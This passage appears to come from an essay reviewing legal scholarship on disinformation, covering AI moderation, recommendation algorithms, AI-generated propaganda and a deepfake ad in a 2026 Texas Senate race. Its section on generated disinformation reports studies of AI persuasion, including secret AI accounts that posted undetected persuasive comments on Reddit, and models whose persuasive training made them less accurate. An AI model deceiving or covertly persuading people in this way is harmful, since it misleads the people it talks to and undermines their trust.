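Pijpers applies the rules to Operation Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign against Western support for Ukraine. Its operators cloned the websites of newspapers such as *Le Monde* and *The Guardian*, filled the copies with false stories and promoted the stories on social media. Pijpers concludes that the campaign violates sovereignty if Russia controls it, because it interferes with the political independence of countries such as France and Germany.

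He doubts that the campaign breaches the rule of non-intervention. It manipulates French and German readers, but he thinks it would be "a stretch" to say that it leaves them no choice. He allows that it might become coercive if it surged during an election. It could also count as coercive if coercion meant depriving a state of control over its affairs, a broader reading than he thinks current law supports. States that reject sovereignty as a binding rule, as the UK does, have a reason to adopt that reading, since they need non-intervention to cover more.

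Dias and Pijpers ask partly different questions. Pijpers asks whether readers can still choose, while Dias asks whether someone is trying to force the state onto a course it would not otherwise take. Her reading seems right for disinformation about the polling date, because a voter who turns up on the wrong day loses the chance to vote. It is much harder to justify calling a cloned newspaper coercive, because its readers, though given false reasons for voting one way or another, can still vote and can check the story elsewhere.

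The R Street Institute, an American think tank, offers some support for that step, pointing out that outside the cyber context the law often treats deception as a substitute for force or coercion. Fraud is the obvious comparison, but a civil fraud claim normally requires that the victim relied on the lie and suffered a loss, whereas Dias would find a breach from a coercive purpose alone. Unless she can distinguish that purpose from an ordinary wish to change another country's policy, her test could cover many of the lies governments tell in diplomacy.

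### Four weaknesses and a possible treaty

Despite these doubts, Hollis wrote a joint article with van Benthem and Dias. They argue that international law already regulates many information operations but is "only partially effective". They identify four weaknesses: application, orientation, complexity and enforcement.

International law is hard to apply to these operations because investigators have to find an operation, identify who is responsible and connect it to the harm. The law also mainly addresses states, while van Benthem and colleagues attribute most operations to other actors. States' duties to protect people cover only part of this activity. The law can also become complex, since a single post about a polling date may fall under sovereignty, non-intervention, due diligence and human rights law, each with its own conditions. No single court or police force enforces international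 law, and courts can generally hear disputes between states only if those states consent.

A dedicated treaty might address some of these problems. Hollis had already called for one set of rules in 2007, in *Why States Need an International Law for Information Operations*. The 2023 article aims to restart discussion of the benefits and drawbacks of a tailored regime.

One danger of a treaty on information operations is that authoritarian governments would help to write it, as with national hate speech laws. During negotiations on a UN cybercrime convention, states proposed offences as vague as "incitement to subversive activities". Dias objected that such offences were incompatible with human rights law. The convention that the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 left them out, but negotiating a new treaty would reopen the argument. Dias notes that even traditional allies disagree about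 which content to prohibit.

Her study therefore recommends three groups of non-binding norms. The first would list suitable responses to lawful but harmful campaigns, such as public education, content labels and changes to algorithms. The second would cover campaigns that may be unlawful and explain when a state breaches rules such as sovereignty or non-intervention. The third would list what is never allowed, including war propaganda and incitement to genocide. All three would protect private speakers' freedom of expression.

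Such norms could make the law easier to follow and give platforms a role, but they would do little for enforcement. Dias argues that states will agree to more when they face no legal sanction. She cites the UN's 2015 norms on cyber operations, which made due diligence a recommendation and let governments discuss practical steps while still disagreeing about whether it was binding. But she would begin with the EU and Canada and then add like-minded states, so Russia, whose campaigns supply many of her examples, would not be among the first to join.

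## AI as moderator, amplifier and author of harmful content

Large platforms rely on software to apply most of the measures Dias recommends, such as labels and lower rankings. She therefore discusses AI both as a tool for finding harmful posts and as the recommendation system that spreads them. Since 2023 she has also written about AI as a source of harmful posts. Her 2022 paper covers moderation in some detail, but she has written only a few sentences about AI-generated content.

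### What a machine may decide

Dias accepts that AI can flag most plainly prohibited posts, provided companies regularly train it on data from the relevant language, culture and region. In her view, a human must then verify every removal. She rules out automated takedowns of limited speech "no matter how advanced the moderation technology purports to be".

Her first reason is that recognising incitement takes contextual and common-sense analysis that an algorithm is "currently unable to make". Her second is that algorithms "can only make quantitative decisions, not qualitative ones". She supports both with books from 2016 and 2019, which predate ChatGPT.

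The claim about quantitative decisions is weak. A language model works by calculating probabilities, but it can also explain why a user seems to be quoting a slur to condemn it. Knowing that the model calculates probabilities is not enough to judge whether that explanation is good. The claim about context is empirical, and the word "currently" allows for it to become outdated.

Two studies from 2025 gave it some support. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's and Amazon's. The services missed hatred expressed in coded language, and wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that challenged hate speech. *Model-Dependent Moderation*, by Fasching and Lelkes, tested seven systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on more than 1.3 million synthetic sentences. The systems often scored the same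 sentence very differently, so whether a post was flagged could depend on which system a platform used.

Less-resourced languages add to the problem. Muhammad and colleagues (2025) built *AfriHate*, a collection of posts in 15 African languages labelled by native speakers, and found that models' performance depended heavily on the language. This supports Dias's condition about local training data. But human reviewers are also scarce for some less-resourced languages, as she acknowledges with the example of Sinhala in Sri Lanka. She suggests sharing the reviewing with recognised civil-society groups and qualified users.

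Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in these tests, so the error rates are a poor guide to what a platform could achieve in late 2026. Even so, they justify testing a system separately in each language before relying on it.

### If accuracy improves

If a model classified posts more accurately than trained moderators in every language, Dias's argument from context would no longer hold, and her rule could start to hurt users. A reviewer with a few seconds per post might overturn correct decisions, and harmful posts would stay up until a human reviewed them.

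Her other grounds for human review are stronger. Under the ICCPR's right to a remedy, a user must be able to challenge a removal before a person or court with the power to reverse it. That justifies appeals to a human, though not necessarily a human check of every removal.

Dias also doubts that a few dominant companies will make "careful, independent decisions at scale". A more accurate model does not remove this concern, because the company still chooses the model and writes its instructions.

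The reason most likely to last is that decisions about limited speech involve moral judgement. People who understand a joke may still disagree about whether a platform should hide it. An AI moderator's accuracy then means its agreement with the people who labelled its training data, and someone still has to decide whose judgement should count.

These grounds support a narrower rule than the one Dias proposes. Platforms could automate measures that are easy to reverse, such as labels, and have people handle appeals and contested removals. Dias mentions only takedowns in her ban on automation, which seems to allow this approach, although she also calls human moderation "indispensable" for limited speech.

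### Juries and community notes

Dias concedes that there will never be enough professional moderators to review every suspect post. She proposes a jury system instead. A platform would randomly select users from a country or region, instruct them on human rights standards, and have them vote on whether to keep, remove or otherwise limit a post. The platform would store the decisions in a public record that nobody can alter, and courts could review the decisions.

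Dias acknowledges that majorities may vote against minorities. Vulnerable or highly visible users, such as female journalists, could therefore nominate a recognised outside moderator to decide on posts they write or receive.

If a platform with a billion users sent a million posts a day to juries of 12, each user would serve about once every 83 days, so the workload is lighter than it sounds. Small language communities would find this harder, and no jury could act quickly enough on a call to violence. The permanent record also needs limits so that it doesn't preserve abuse the jury has voted to remove.

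There is little direct evidence on such juries. Participants in Fan and Zhang's small study *Digital Juries* (2020) considered the juries fairer than ordinary moderation but disagreed about whether the verdicts should bind the platform.

The closest system in wide use is Community Notes on X, which Meta has adapted for its own platforms. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and X publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Unlike Dias's basic vote, this prevents a simple majority from deciding the outcome. But the volunteers sign themselves up, and they add information without deciding whether a post stays up.

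Slaughter and colleagues (2025) followed about 40,000 posts on X and estimated that a note cut later reposts by about 46%. Over a post's whole life, the estimated reduction was only about 12%, because most sharing happened before the note appeared. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that X had left more than 90% of notes unpublished.

A jury would at least have to reach a verdict, which is an advantage in disputes over hate speech. For factual claims, notes seem better because they leave the speech in place. In 2025 X began letting AI systems draft notes while human raters decided which to publish, which keeps the judgement with users, as Dias wants.

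### Recommendation algorithms

Under Dias's factors, amplification by algorithms and bots strengthens the case for limiting a post. But the person who wrote a post does not control the platform's algorithm, so it would be unfair to delete the post mainly because the platform promoted it. It is usually more proportionate to stop recommending it.

Dias also wants independent checks on the algorithms, with protection for trade secrets. She suggests redesigning them to promote a diversity of views and letting users opt out of curated feeds. The EU's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits and to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling.

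Opting out of algorithmic feeds has mixed effects. Guess and colleagues (2023) moved a random sample of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. On Facebook these users saw less uncivil content, but on both platforms they saw more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not change measurably. User control may therefore help more against abuse than against disinformation.

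Changing what the algorithm promotes looks more promising. During the 2024 US campaign, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to identify posts on X that expressed hostility towards political opponents, and moved them up or down the feeds of 1,256 participants. Over ten days, this shifted feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The effect was small, but the experiment removed no posts. It also shows how much moderation and recommendation can overlap, because using a model to rank posts by their content involves the kind of decision about limited speech that Dias wants humans to make.

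### Generated disinformation

In a November 2023 study for the EU and Canada, Dias writes that AI-generated information operations "can be cheaper, more widespread and persuasive", and harder to detect, than campaigns run by people. She concludes that this raises the risk of harm. She later adds that states should ensure that nobody uses AI products, especially chatbots, to carry out unlawful information operations. This recommendation is part of her discussion of due diligence, which requires only reasonable efforts, not the guarantee that "ensure" suggests.

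Later evidence supports the claims about cost and reach. In *Generative Propaganda*, Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a Russian-linked news site before and after it adopted OpenAI's tools. Afterwards, the site published more articles on a wider range of topics, and readers in a survey experiment found the new articles as persuasive as the old ones. Video has become cheaper too. An advocate quoted in Tuquero's *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (2026) said that fabricating footage of an opponent would once have required "a full movie studio".

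Early evidence suggested that AI could persuade people about as well as human propagandists. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein and colleagues showed 8,221 Americans either real articles from Russian and Iranian campaigns, versions written by GPT-3, or no article. Of those shown no article, 24.4% agreed with the main claim, compared with 43.5% of those shown GPT-3's versions and 47.4% of those shown the originals. When people edited the prompts or selected the best outputs, GPT-3's versions were as persuasive as the originals.

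Conversations seem to be more persuasive than articles. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 models. The chats were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a static message. Training models to persuade raised their effect by up to 51%, but the techniques that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

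Lin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that argued for real candidates. Before the 2024 US election, one arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar tests in Canada and Poland produced shifts of around ten points. But the participants had agreed to talk with a chatbot, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters' attention.

The claim about detection has the most troubling support. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView over several months. According to their draft paper, no user raised the suspicion that the comments were AI-generated. The forum's moderators condemned the experiment when they learned of it in 2025, and the researchers decided not to publish.

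Dias's cautious claim that generated campaigns "can be" more persuasive is therefore justified. She reasonably infers a greater risk of harm from this, but the size of that risk in real elections is much less certain. According to Tuquero, AI did not play an outsized role in spreading misinformation in the 2024 US election.

Persuasive AI can also correct false beliefs. Dias's 2022 paper mentioned chatbots that reply to hateful posts. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced participants' belief in a chosen conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the effect lasted at least two months. A rule against all persuasive chatbots would therefore prevent some useful speech.

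### Whether AI needs its own treaty

Dias set out her general position on AI regulation in *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty*, published in Just Security in January 2024. She wrote it with Rashmin Sagoo, who directed the international law programme at Chatham House. They argue that international law is "technology neutral", meaning its rules mostly govern conduct, whatever tools are used. The International Court of Justice, for example, has applied the rules on force and armed conflict to every kind of weapon.

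AI is already subject to law. For example, the principle of non-intervention covers the use of AI to influence elections. A new treaty is therefore "not a given", and states should first work out where existing rules fall short. Dias and Sagoo do not reject a treaty outright, but they warn that treaties take years, that technology may overtake them, and that governments might dilute existing standards to reach agreement.

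Dias's argument shows that existing international law applies to AI, but a rule can apply to a technology without giving much guidance on it. The principle of non-intervention, for example, does not settle whether the maker of a video generator must mark its output. Dias's legality test also requires a law precise enough for users to follow, so her framework needs specific domestic legislation even if it needs no new treaty. One of her clearest authorities on false information, the 1936 broadcasting convention, covers a single technology and specifies exactly which transmissions states must stop. However, few states have joined it, which supports her doubts about treaties.

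Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark synthetic output in a form that machines can detect. People who use AI to create deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, though the duty is lighter for evident satire. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date, but the European Commission later proposed giving companies more time to add the marks for generators already on the market.

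The Council of Europe opened a broader convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024, eight months after the *Just Security* article. It requires parties to protect democratic processes and adopt transparency measures, including measures for identifying AI-generated content. The convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members.

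The convention partly supports the warning about diluted standards. It exempts activities that protect national security, and it lets each government choose how to cover private companies. But it also has a provision on identifying AI-generated content, which the ICCPR lacks, so a specific treaty can supplement the older rules without replacing them.

Another option is to negotiate about one problem at a time. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) recommends targeted regimes, arguing that a narrower agenda makes agreement easier. Its main example is armed conflict. Elections seem a less likely candidate for such a regime, since governments themselves run influence campaigns. According to Poggiali and Itodo's *Why We Should All Be Worried About AI in Elections* (2026), all 193 UN members met in Geneva in July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance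 but paid little attention to elections.

Dias has since applied the technology-neutral argument to AI agents, systems that can act without continuous human oversight. In *Governing AI Agents Globally* (Just Security, 2025), she notes that an agent able to post on social media could spread disinformation by mistake or through misuse. She concedes that there is an important gap in state responsibility, because an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state and states usually answer only for harm they could foresee. The gap is narrower when an intelligence agency deliberately deploys an agent, since the agency's own conduct engages the state's responsibility, and much wider when a private agent behaves in ways nobody expected.

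Little of Dias's work at Partnership on AI concerns speech. Her September 2025 policy brief, *AI Agents & Global Governance*, lists election interference and limits on free expression among the risks, but it covers the governance of AI agents in general. Partnership on AI's *Resource Library* lists one later item under her name up to October 2026, on AI assurance (checking whether AI systems are trustworthy) in developing economies. Her detailed rules for online speech thus date from before generated video became a routine campaign tool.

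### A fabricated candidate in Texas

During the 2026 race for a US Senate seat in Texas, Republican Ken Paxton's campaign released an ad featuring an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the fake Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. Dias's framework can be applied to the ad, though she has not expressed the resulting view herself.

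Paxton was the state's attorney general, but he was campaigning as a candidate, so the ad counts as private speech. It does not incite discrimination, hostility or violence. Article 19 therefore protects it in principle, even though the monologue is false, and Dias's heightened protection for politicians' statements applies too. Any restriction would have to pass the four-part test.

Legality is the first obstacle. No federal law regulates AI in political ads, as Dale Leal (2026) notes in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a Texas bill that would have required disclosure passed the state House but stalled in the Senate. Texas does have a 2019 law against deepfake videos made to deceive voters. By Dias's standards, that law is too narrow because it covers only the 30 days before an election, and too harsh because it carries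 up to a year in jail, whereas she argues that criminal law should not target information manipulation.

A better law could pursue the legitimate aim of protecting Talarico's reputation and the rights of voters. A clear label would be the mildest measure likely to work. According to Rogelberg, more than 70% of the 220 AI-made campaign videos the Wesleyan Media Project had found by 11 October carried no disclosure.

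The label would have to be conspicuous. In March the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had released its own 85-second deepfake of Talarico, with "AI GENERATED" in small, faint type for most of its length. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, told Dale that he had not noticed the words at first (*Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*). Even a clear label may not be enough, since voters can recognise an ad as AI-made and still be influenced by its claims.

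Removing the ad would protect Talarico better, but it would also take a candidate's message out of the campaign. A false polling date can make people miss the vote before anyone corrects it, but Talarico could, and did, answer the video publicly. A prominent label with a link to his response seems proportionate under Dias's factors, and removal would require evidence that the label and link had failed.

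Such evidence is hard to find. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) puts that spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. The increase shows how quickly the practice has grown, but not how many votes the ads changed.

The Texas campaign also offers some support for technology neutrality. Talarico had said that the southern border should have a giant welcome mat "and a lock on the door". Tuquero reports that critics, including Paxton, often left out the part about the lock. A shortened quotation can mislead voters as effectively as a fabricated video, but a rule that requires labels only on AI-generated content would not cover it.
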